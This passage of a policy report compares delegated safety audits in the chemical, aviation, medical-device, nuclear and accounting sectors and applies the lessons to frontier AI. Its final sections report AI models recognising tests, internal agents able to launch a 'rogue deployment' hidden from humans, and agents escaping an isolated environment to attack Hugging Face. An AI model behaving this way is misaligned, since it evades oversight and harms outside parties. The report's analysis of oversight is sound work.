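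Results for government debt are mixed. According to *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after another agency, DBRS, did. Regulatory pressure weakened the tendency to inflate ratings to win business. Competition between verifiers therefore does not always lower standards, but whoever licenses them should expect it to unless someone checks their work.

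### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984 and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 its main American trade association created Responsible Care, a set of codes covering more than 100 management practices, and required all members to adopt them.

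Members had to pursue "ongoing reduction" of waste, but each company set its own targets, and its chief executive signed an annual self-assessment that no outsider had to verify. A board member of the association described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had expelled nobody by the time of the first large study of the programme.

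*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used data on the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the federal government. It covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry.

Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members, as were large and well-known ones. After the programme began, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. This difference was not statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so they are cautious about saying that the programme made things worse, but they found no sign that it helped. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a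 member could truthfully advertise large improvements that the programme had not caused.

In a draft of a later study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger criticise this work for using noisy data on factory output and not fully correcting for which companies chose to join. The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and reaches a harsher conclusion, that members' plants had 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than they would have had outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year over that period.

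The same two economists found that Responsible Care did reduce accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3%. That is probably too high. According to their presentation of the study, the estimate is significant only at the 10% level and implies that members' plants would have had an accident rate of 4.3% without the programme, almost four times the rate at non-members' plants. A second method, which matches similar plants, gives a smaller but still worthwhile reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

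They argue that the results differ because a company bears much of the cost of its own accidents, through insurance, lawsuits and damaged equipment, and can often prevent them by getting managers to pay attention. Cutting pollution takes expensive new equipment and mainly benefits other people. They conclude that self-regulation works best as a complement to public regulation, which already applied to all of these plants.

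The association later made outside certification compulsory. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic compared members and non-members before and after the 2005 change and found no significant effect on accidents. An outside check does not automatically help, though serious accidents are so rare that the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

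The programme may have served the industry's reputation better than the public. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that one company's accident did less harm to other chemical companies after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. Members would deserve this protection if they had become safer, but the finding also means that a voluntary programme can relieve the pressure on its members whether or not they improve.

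### From factories to frontier AI

Studies in several industries and a randomised trial have found that auditors favour whoever can hire and dismiss them, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to AI. The pressure could be stronger in frontier AI. A garage that fails a car may lose one customer among thousands, but a verifier with five equal clients would lose a fifth of its income if one left. However, Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors have more reason to protect their reputations where a few firms dominate the market, though they add that recent American experience shows this is not enough to keep reports reliable.

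Back-checks should also work for AI tests that produce a number. They would work better in one respect, because a factory's emissions vary from day to day while a saved copy of a model stays the same. A second team could repeat thousands of attacks on the same version and should get a similar success rate. But the Gujarat colleges compared their readings with a legal limit, such as 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre of air, so it was clear what counted as a false pass. No such limit exists for the overall risk of catastrophe, so a back-check could show that two verifiers disagree about whether a model's safeguards are adequate, but not which one is right.

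Surprise visits would help less with AI than with industrial plants. Plant operators knew when auditors were coming and could run their pollution controls that day, and unannounced back-checks made this harder. An AI model can sometimes detect a test from the test's content, even if nobody has warned the developer.

Because there are few frontier AI developers, an agency would need to recheck a larger share of audits than the 20% rechecked in Gujarat. Suppose five developers each release two models a year, giving ten audits, and 29% of audits contain a false pass. An agency that rechecked 20% would recheck two a year, and the chance that both were sound is 0.71², or about 50%, so a badly corrupted system would look clean about every other year. If the agency rechecked all ten, the chance of finding no false pass would fall to about 3%. The agency would therefore need to recheck every important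 audit, which is feasible because there are so few.

Random assignment is harder to copy because a new market for AI verifiers might have only two or three firms, whereas Gujarat had between 34 and 42 audit firms during the trial. A developer could build close relationships with every verifier in so small a market. Each verifier would also need months to learn a developer's systems, and Duflo and colleagues accept that assignments should last longer than a year where auditors need this kind of preparation. The supply-chain study suggests that familiarity also has a downside, so a public body might assign a verifier for two or three years and then replace it.

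Catastrophes are too rare to show whether audits and self-regulation are working. King and Lenox left accidents out of their measure of performance for that reason, and Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied 304 accidents and still found only weak statistical evidence. If each of five developers had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and a new audit system halved that chance, the probability of seeing no catastrophe in ten years would be about 61% without the system and 78% with it. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the audits had helped.

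Officials would then be tempted to count audits, findings and corrective actions instead. These counts can rise without any improvement in detection, as in the inspection experiment, where citations more than doubled but the worst polluters remained as hard to find as before. Testing verifiers with planted flaws would avoid this problem.

The chemical industry's experience is harder to apply. King and Lenox note that small groups may cooperate without sanctions, because one large member can value the group's reputation enough to contribute more than its share. Five AI developers are a much smaller group than the association's 180 companies, so a voluntary pact between them might work better than Responsible Care did. But they also compete more directly, and the contrast between accidents and pollution suggests they would be more likely to keep promises that protect themselves. A developer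 loses a great deal if someone steals its model, so it has more reason to follow a shared code on security than one that delays a release to protect strangers.

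## Cases in which safety or audit powers were delegated

Studies of thousands of audits can show how auditors behave on average, but not much about what a government does when an important mandate holder fails. Official investigators have examined this closely in aviation, where manufacturers' own employees held the delegated power; in medical devices, where an outside certifier held it; in nuclear power, where an industry body did; and in accounting, where outside auditors did.

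### Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the design of each new type of American aircraft and certifies that every aircraft built to that design is safe to fly. For more than 50 years it has let manufacturers' employees do part of both jobs. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, describes how a programme called Organization Designation Authorization changed this arrangement. The FAA had previously appointed individual engineers, who dealt regularly with an FAA official. Under the new programme, which Boeing joined in 2009, the company appointed and managed the engineers itself, and its managers stood between them and the FAA's experts.

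In principle, the FAA would delegate the approval of well-understood, low-risk designs and keep new or safety-critical ones for its own engineers. It could review the designees' work and remove anyone who did it badly. A 2015 settlement over earlier failings also required the two most senior people in Boeing's programme to stop advocating for the company.

About 45 FAA staff oversaw roughly 1,500 Boeing designees. Only 24 were engineers, so each engineer had more than 60 designees to watch. On the 737 MAX, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks in 2013, but by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. Removing a designee was rare and slow, and one case took more than three years.

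The FAA at first kept some tasks that it later delegated, including the handling of safety documents for MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a pilot's command. MCAS relied on a single sensor on the outside of the fuselage. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, the sensor gave false readings, MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down, and the pilots could not recover. The two crashes killed 346 people.

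Some designees had known about the danger for years. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes pilots will respond within four seconds. Four designees knew of this test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2013 a designee agreed to a plan to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might bring more certification work and pilot training. In 2016 another designee questioned whether pilots could cope with repeated activations, but raised this only inside Boeing.

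In many of these cases, the designees broke no rule by staying silent, because they had no general duty to pass on safety concerns. They also had reasons to keep quiet. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the designees who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

More outspoken designees might not have been enough, because the FAA also handled information badly. Its test pilots knew that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful in 2016, but the FAA office that let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual did not learn this until after the first crash. FAA managers also sometimes overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour. The committee's staff investigated only Boeing's programme, so their findings may not hold for other manufacturers.

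On November 26, 2019, the FAA took back from Boeing's designees the power to issue airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft. The FAA explained that it had not foreseen so large a backlog of undelivered aircraft when it delegated the power (Fortune, 2019). To regain it, Boeing would have to show, among other things, that its quality control and delivery processes worked properly (AIN, 2019). The FAA also said it had enough inspectors to do the work. It planned for its own staff to review each new aircraft in person (FAA, *737 MAX Timeline*, 2022). In February 2022 the FAA also took back the power to certify new 787s, whose production flaws included gaps between fuselage panels (Michigan Public, 2022).

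The power that had failed before the crashes was design approval, not the issuing of airworthiness certificates. As Airways explains, a certificate covers an individual aircraft, while the fault in MCAS lay in the approved design. Boeing kept its wider authorisation, including much of the design work. The FAA could replace the people who signed off finished aircraft, but it had nobody to replace hundreds of specialised engineers. In December 2020, Congress passed a separate law on design approval that restricted the delegation of safety-critical features, gave the FAA a say over who became a designee, and penalised companies for interfering with designees.

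Direct inspection did not solve Boeing's production problems either. On January 5, 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX. Boeing had delivered the plane two months earlier, when only the FAA could issue its airworthiness certificate. An official who examines a finished aircraft can easily miss a mistake that workers have since covered with a wall panel. Mike Whitaker, then head of the FAA, called for a re-examination of delegation, and the FAA considered having an independent third party oversee Boeing's inspections.

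The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General then examined how the FAA checked Boeing's factories. *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) counted more than 300 FAA audits over three years, though FAA policy required only 54. But inspectors largely chose what to examine from experience and seldom visited outside the weekday first shift. When they assessed risks at the 787 assembly plant, they did not ask Boeing for data on which areas produced work that had to be redone. This resembles the inspection experiment in Gujarat, where many more visits achieved little.

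The inspector general also found that the FAA had no criteria for returning a delegated power. In a letter to Congress, the FAA named some indicators it would use, including a stable production system and less work done out of sequence. But it published no threshold for these indicators, so neither Boeing nor the public could tell how close the company was to meeting them.

Boeing changed how it managed its designees. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, which a panel of outside experts completed in February 2024, found that the changes had reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that the company could still punish designees through their pay or by ranking them higher on the furlough list. The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations in its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation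 Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

The FAA has since returned the certification power to Boeing in stages. From September 29, 2025, the FAA (2025) let Boeing's designees and FAA inspectors issue certificates for some aircraft in alternating weeks. The FAA (2026) reported that the two groups' findings on production quality were comparable over eight months, and it gave Boeing back the power for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft on July 20, 2026. It had withdrawn the power for the 737 MAX more than six and a half years earlier.

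The alternating weeks were a sensible test because the FAA could compare Boeing's judgement with its own on the same production lines. But Boeing knew it was being tested and had good reason to be careful. The comparable results over eight months are therefore better evidence that Boeing's designees could do the job than that they would keep doing it under pressure to deliver aircraft.

### PIP and TÜV Rheinland

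Before selling a breast implant in the European Union, a manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. The manufacturer chooses the notified body and pays its fees. In 1997 the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, to assess its quality system. With TÜV Rheinland's certificate, PIP could sell its implants throughout the EU without any government approving them first.

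TÜV Rheinland had to inspect PIP periodically, and EU law also allowed it to make surprise visits and test products. German authorities supervised TÜV Rheinland, while French authorities watched for problems with implants already on sale. None of these authorities routinely repeated TÜV Rheinland's work.

PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper silicone gel than the one in its approved design. Its staff hid the material and falsified records before TÜV Rheinland's auditors arrived. The auditors visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, usually with notice, and never examined the company's business records or tested an implant. Comparing PIP's purchases of approved gel with the number of implants it sold would probably have exposed the fraud. The US Food and Drug Administration found serious manufacturing faults at PIP in 2000, when it inspected the production of a saline-filled implant.

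French inspectors discovered the unapproved gel in March 2010, after surgeons had reported unusually many ruptures. By then, some 300,000 to 400,000 women around the world had received PIP implants. France banned the implants, PIP collapsed, and in 2013 a court in Marseille sentenced its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison for fraud. But Germany did not withdraw TÜV Rheinland's authorisation, and TÜV Rheinland went on certifying medical devices.

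Patients then sought damages from TÜV Rheinland, which replied that PIP had deceived it too. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had had her implants removed, took her claim to Germany's highest civil court, which asked the EU's Court of Justice what a notified body had to do. In February 2017 the Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine business records or test products, but that if it had evidence that a device might break the rules, it had to take all the steps necessary to find out whether it did. The court left it to national law to decide whether patients could claim damages when a notified body failed in this duty.

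Schmitt lost in Germany that June because the courts found no such warning signs in the case. In 2020 the same German court took a more favourable view of claims in principle and sent a health insurer's case against TÜV Rheinland back for reconsideration. French courts had reached conflicting decisions since 2013, but in May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal held that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

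Liability came more than ten years after the fraud was discovered, and it depended on where a patient sued. A certifier in 2005 could hardly have predicted this, so the prospect of liability probably did little to make TÜV Rheinland more careful. The FRONTIER Act would remove most of even that uncertain threat for verifiers of AI models, making it more important that officials can find poor work themselves.

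The EU tightened supervision before the lawsuits ended. In 2013 the European Commission told notified bodies to make unannounced visits and began joining national authorities' assessments of those bodies. A new regulation on medical devices, which took full effect in May 2021, made these practices much stricter. A notified body must now visit a manufacturer without warning at least once every five years and test samples of its products. A lead auditor generally may not audit the same company for more than three years in a row. Expert panels can also examine a notified body's assessment of some high-risk implants.

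Manufacturers still choose and pay their certifiers, so the reform kept the incentive that the Gujarat trial removed. Stricter standards also reduced the supply of certifiers. Only about 20 notified bodies had qualified under the regulation when it took effect, and manufacturers could not get certificates in time. In 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines for older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the risk. A government licensing AI verifiers could face the same choice between accepting weaker verifiers and delaying the verification requirement.

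### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission led by John Kemeny blamed both the utility and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, and urged the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company operating a nuclear power plant in the United States joined.

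The power formally delegated to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is narrow. In 1985 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided to rely on INPO's accreditation of training programmes instead of writing its own training rules. A federal appeals court held in 1990 that Congress had required the NRC to issue rules. The NRC then issued them, but continued to accept INPO's accreditation as a way of meeting them. INPO also evaluates how well each plant is run. These evaluations add to public regulation rather than replace it, because the NRC never gave up its power to inspect plants, fine their owners or close them.

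About every two years, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team of roughly 20 people, including staff from other utilities, to a nuclear plant for about two weeks. They watch operators at work, interview managers and grade the plant from 1 to 5. INPO presents the grades to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting, where the head of a badly run plant has to face the others. The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill described this system in detail and recommended a similar one for offshore drilling.

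The other executives care about a bad grade because an accident at that plant could hurt their own companies. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other*, since another serious accident anywhere might turn the public against every nuclear plant. The law also requires every reactor owner to contribute if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own liability insurance covers, currently up to about $158 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors could therefore owe about $1.58 billion for an accident at another company's plant.

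Insurance against damage to the plants adds to the pressure. Utilities buy much of it from a mutual company they jointly own, which requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. A poor evaluation therefore costs a utility money even if the NRC takes no action. The utilities also have reason to want honest grades because they would share the insurer's losses.

Peer pressure alone failed at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. INPO criticised the plant repeatedly during the 1980s, but its managers did little. In March 1987, after receiving a tip, the NRC found that operators had been sleeping in the control room and ordered the plant to shut down.

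INPO's criticism had far more effect once the plant was closed. In early 1988, INPO president Zack Pate sent the company's leaders a scathing assessment of how they had run the plant and responded to earlier warnings. The company's president resigned and its chairman retired early. The NRC fined the company $1.25 million and let the first reactor restart in 1989 under new management.

At Peach Bottom, the NRC suspended the utility's permission to operate and left INPO's role unchanged. The NRC could close the plant, but INPO knew more about the utility's managers and could shame them in front of their peers. Rees compares the NRC to a gorilla in the closet, which INPO could rely on without mentioning it. But INPO had been issuing warnings for years before the shutdown, so the threat of closure had little effect until the NRC carried it out.

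American nuclear plants became much more reliable after INPO's creation. In 1980 they produced less than 60% of the electricity they could have produced by running at full power all year, and since the early 2000s the figure has been around 90%. Unplanned emergency shutdowns also became much rarer. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but during the same years the NRC wrote many new safety rules and put more inspectors at plants, and utilities had commercial reasons to keep their reactors running.

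Two layers of oversight can also miss the same problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed, and the NRC had let the owner postpone an inspection. The NRC's inspector general later found that the owner's cost of shutting down early had strongly influenced that decision.

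An INPO for AI would lack some of the original's advantages. American utilities in the 1980s mostly had local monopolies, so one could teach another how to run a reactor without losing customers. An AI developer that shared its methods might lose its lead. Developers also lack the utilities' shared liability for one another's accidents, although Congress could create it. And INPO works alongside a regulator that can close a plant, whereas CAISI cannot block a release.

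### Arthur Andersen

Since the 1930s, American law has required companies that sell shares to the public to have an independent accountant check their accounts. Congress considered using government auditors and decided to rely on private firms, which the companies choose and pay. In 1984 the Supreme Court called the auditor's role a "public watchdog" function that demands complete fidelity to the public trust.

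The SEC could discipline auditors or bar them from the work, but it left most routine supervision to the profession. Large firms reviewed one another's work every three years. The accountants' own association funded the Public Oversight Board that monitored these reviews.

Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. In June 2001 it paid a $7 million fine over false accounts at Waste Management and agreed to a court order forbidding further violations. It also audited Enron, an energy trader that had hidden large debts in partnerships outside its published accounts. Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, of which $27 million was for consulting and other non-audit work. An auditor who lost Enron as a client would have lost Andersen that income as well as the audit fee.

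Andersen's staff destroyed large numbers of Enron documents in October and November 2001, as the SEC began investigating. Enron filed for bankruptcy in December. Around the same time, Deloitte, a rival firm, completed its regular review of Andersen and passed it. Large firms had reason to review one another leniently, since the firm under review might later review them.

In March 2002 the Justice Department charged Arthur Andersen as a firm with obstruction of justice, and clients began to leave at once. A jury convicted it in June. SEC rules barred firms convicted of a felony from auditing public companies, so Andersen gave up that work at the end of August. It had employed about 28,000 people in the United States, few of whom had ever worked on Enron. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but the firm had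 already collapsed.

Andersen's collapse was effectively a revocation, though no regulator had first weighed the benefits of removing the firm against the costs. Its appeal succeeded three years later, too late to save the firm. An authority that can suspend a mandate quickly therefore also needs a quick way to reverse mistaken suspensions.

Within weeks of the verdict, Congress replaced the profession's self-supervision with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), created by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002. The PCAOB is a nonprofit corporation that registers auditors, sets their standards, inspects their work and can fine or expel them. Like FINRA, it is a private body under the SEC, but the SEC appoints its board members and approves its budget, and fees from public companies and brokers pay for it. It inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least every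 three years. The Act also barred auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit, and required firms to change the partner in charge of each audit every five years. Companies still pay their auditors, but a committee of independent directors now hires them, rather than the managers whose accounts they check.

In 2023, PCAOB inspectors still found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed. They choose many audits because they expect problems, so the share among all audits is probably lower. Public inspectors can be compromised too. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG, one of the four remaining large firms, obtained confidential lists of audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. Some of the information came from a PCAOB employee who hoped for a job at the firm. KPMG reworked some of those audits before the inspectors arrived, and it paid a $50 million penalty in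 2019.

The more lasting problem was that Andersen's collapse had left only four large firms. A 2003 study by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, found that these four audited over 78% of American public companies, and that those companies accounted for 99% of all public companies' sales. A multinational could not easily use a smaller firm. Because the new law barred auditors from doing much consulting work for their clients, a company that used one large firm for its audit and another for consulting might have only two left to choose from.

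Prosecutors faced this problem in 2005, when KPMG admitted helping wealthy clients evade billions of dollars in tax through fraudulent shelters. A conviction could have destroyed the firm, much as it had Andersen, and left only three large accounting firms. Prosecutors openly considered the harm that a conviction would do to innocent employees and financial markets, as the formal model of credible revocation predicts. The Justice Department agreed to defer the prosecution if KPMG paid $456 million, closed part of its tax business and accepted an outside monitor. The firm kept to the terms, and prosecutors dropped the charge in 2007.

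KPMG's settlement was also a harsher punishment than Andersen's $7 million fine. A regulator that needs a company to survive can still fine it heavily, close one line of its business and put a monitor inside it. But the other large firms could see that the government would probably not destroy one of them. With about five frontier developers, and perhaps fewer verifiers able to test their models, AI regulators would start with roughly the problem audit regulators ended up with, which is having too few firms to be willing to close one.

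### Which checks were present

The table compares the checks in place before each failure. For INPO, it refers to the period before the Peach Bottom shutdown.

| Check | Boeing | TÜV Rheinland | INPO | Arthur Andersen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence from the company under review | None, as designees were its employees | Partial, as PIP chose and paid it | Partial, as utilities jointly ran it | Partial, as clients chose and paid it |
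| Public body able to stop the activity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Officials inspecting for themselves | Some, with few engineers | Little before 2010 | Yes | Little |
| Sanctions short of revocation | Fines and a settlement | None of note | Grades, premiums and NRC fines | Fine and court order |
| Peers who would pay for a failure | No | No | Yes | No |
| Available replacement | For signing off aircraft, but hardly for design | Other notified bodies | NRC, for part of the work | Four large rivals |

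A public body could stop the activity in all four cases, so having this power was not enough to prevent failure. INPO stands out because its members would pay for one another's accidents and because public inspectors worked alongside it. But it differs from the others in its technology, its lack of competition and the shock that led to its creation. Four cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered, if any.

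The selection of cases also makes it harder to estimate how often delegation fails. Boeing, PIP and Andersen are famous because they failed, while the many delegations that work attract few official investigations. According to the House committee's figures, American airlines had only one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, while manufacturers were doing much of the FAA's certification work. A fair estimate would have to include that record, though it does not excuse the 737 MAX.

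*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes in industries such as aviation, finance and telecommunications. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where potential harm was large, risks were uncertain, information was sensitive and claims were costly to verify. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most critical model tests because all four conditions apply to frontier AI. They describe who does the auditing but do not measure how well it works or claim to show cause and effect.

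It can be difficult to describe who does the work when oversight is delegated. Four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018, according to FAA data cited by the House committee. Yet aviation has been classed as an industry in which public bodies are heavily involved at every stage of an audit.

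## What outside auditors can check at a frontier developer

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors examine the whole company, because examining only the models on sale would miss dangers that arise before a release or elsewhere in the company. It groups the dangers into deliberate misuse of a model, unintended behaviour by the model, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. For each danger, the auditor would check whether the company's claims are true and compare its conduct with its own policies, the law and good industry practice.

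An audit on these lines could cover:

- the company's published claims, which the auditor checks against test records or by repeating the tests;
- its security, including who can copy a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that define the model;
- its internal processes, such as who approved a release, what evidence they saw and whether anyone objected;
- its models, including unreleased ones that only the company uses.

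Audits should cover unreleased models because developers do their own research with AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. A faulty agent could damage that research or leak data even if the developer never sold access to the agent.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

With black-box access, an auditor sends requests to a model and reads the answers, as a customer would. The auditor can then count how often the safeguards fail under a given set of attacks. But when the model refuses a dangerous request, the auditor cannot tell whether the model would have been able to fulfill it.

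Grey-box access adds some things customers do not see, such as a version of the model with weaker safeguards, earlier versions saved during training, or the model's full chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before answering). The auditor can then measure what the model can do without its usual safeguards and look for the reasons behind a suspicious answer.

White-box access lets an auditor examine a model's weights and its internal computations as it runs. The auditor can train the model further to bring out abilities that ordinary requests miss, or look for signs of deception that never appear in the text. Researchers can so far interpret only part of these computations, so white-box access does not make the model fully transparent.

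The difference between these levels can be large. Suppose an unprotected model gives useful help with 60% of requests about a weapon, and its safeguards block 98% of all such requests. A black-box auditor would see useful help in about 1.2% of attempts, while a thief who stole the weights and disabled the safeguards would get it in 60%.

Auditors also need information about how the developer built the model. Without training records, for example, they cannot tell whether the model had already seen the test questions. Black-box access and brief documentation may be enough for a minor update to a familiar model, but auditors need much deeper access and more documentation for a new and more dangerous one.

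### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mainly assesses a particular system. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 the best of current practice and a suitable baseline for frontier AI generally. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's word and an assessment of risks across the whole company. At AAL-3, auditors would rely even less on the company's word, and at AAL-4 they could rule out any significant deception by the company.

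AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. An auditor today can catch a careless developer and may catch a dishonest one, but cannot rule out that the company withheld records or supplied a different model for testing. PIP's staff deceived TÜV Rheinland's auditors in much the same way when they hid the unapproved gel. A government that let a developer test its own models could not yet rely on an audit to expose a well-planned fraud.

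Like Kalkar and colleagues, Brundage and colleagues would have each finding apply only to the version of the system it covers. Each finding would state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them no longer held. Auditors would periodically review things that change slowly, such as safety culture, return after a major release or serious incident, and use automated checks for whatever changes from day to day.

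Under their plan, private companies and nonprofits would do the auditing. A nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB would supervise them under government-approved standards and could revoke their accreditation. Several contributors work for organisations that already assess frontier models, so they have an interest in seeing this market grow. Their admission that the two highest levels are out of reach is more credible for that reason.

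### The case for public testers

Stein and colleagues would have government do more of the auditing. They studied nine cases, eight American and one European, from critical sectors with a high rate of innovation, including aircraft certification, medical software approval and financial auditing. They divided each audit into designing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it, and recorded whether public or private bodies did each part. They also ranked the industries on conditions such as potential harm, uncertainty and market concentration. Public bodies did more of the auditing in markets dominated by a few companies, as frontier AI is.

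Some of Stein and colleagues' measures are crude. For example, they estimate an industry's uncertainty partly from the length of its technical standards, and public concern from the number of Google News results. They also assume, rather than test, that oversight works well when the auditor suits the industry's conditions. Yet their cases include the arrangements that failed at Enron and on the 737 MAX.

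Stein and colleagues want public bodies to take part in critical tests, mainly those that need grey-box or white-box access. Private firms under public oversight could do black-box tests and audits of governance and security, which are already routine in other industries. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public employees for this, as in nuclear safety, though they call the figure a first, simplistic estimate. CAISI's budget is far too small to employ that many people.

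They prefer public testers partly for reasons of secrecy, since anyone with deep access becomes a target for thieves. METR (2026), a Californian nonprofit that has done most of the published outside reviews of developers, reported two security incidents. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them use public models at METR's expense, and in May they tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive but called both incidents near-misses. Governments are not necessarily safer. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* lists the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British department among recent victims of AI-assisted attacks.

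### What reviewers have seen and found

METR's early reviews started from the developer's own account of the risk. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR checked this argument:

1. On August 20, Anthropic gave a small METR team an unredacted draft, and later an internal critique of it.
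2. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, such as that it knew of no reason to distrust the model's written reasoning.
3. METR followed up on five subjects, including how well Anthropic's monitoring worked and how much computing power had gone into the models.
4. METR sought private interviews with employees who had not seen the company's answers, but managed only one by the time it published.
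5. Both sides revised their documents, and METR published its review on October 28.

Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure could have made the reasoning less reliable as evidence. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR could not directly verify the computing estimates. It agreed that the risk was low, but thought Anthropic had overstated how far it could rule out effects from the model recognising a test.

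In its 2026 reviews, METR reached similar conclusions but expressed its doubts more explicitly. In March, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low but not negligible risk of catastrophe through its own misbehaviour, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the same model posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR found the evidence did not support the claim, partly because it relied on a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and the absence of public reports of such automation.

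In both cases METR relied partly on what had happened since the release. An auditor who had to approve a model before release would not have that evidence, so these reviews probably make pre-release auditing look easier than it is.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also covers models inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over four weeks. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to information about how they used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without human knowledge. METR could not have supported this finding with black-box tests of released products.

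Access to OpenAI has been briefer. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* describes how OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three outside researchers who investigated had six days on site, after an initial offer of two. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

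The volume of records will be a problem for any auditor of AI agents. Suppose an agent misbehaves once in every 10,000 sessions. An auditor who read 10,000 randomly chosen sessions would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one case. At five minutes a session, the reading would take one person about 21 working weeks.

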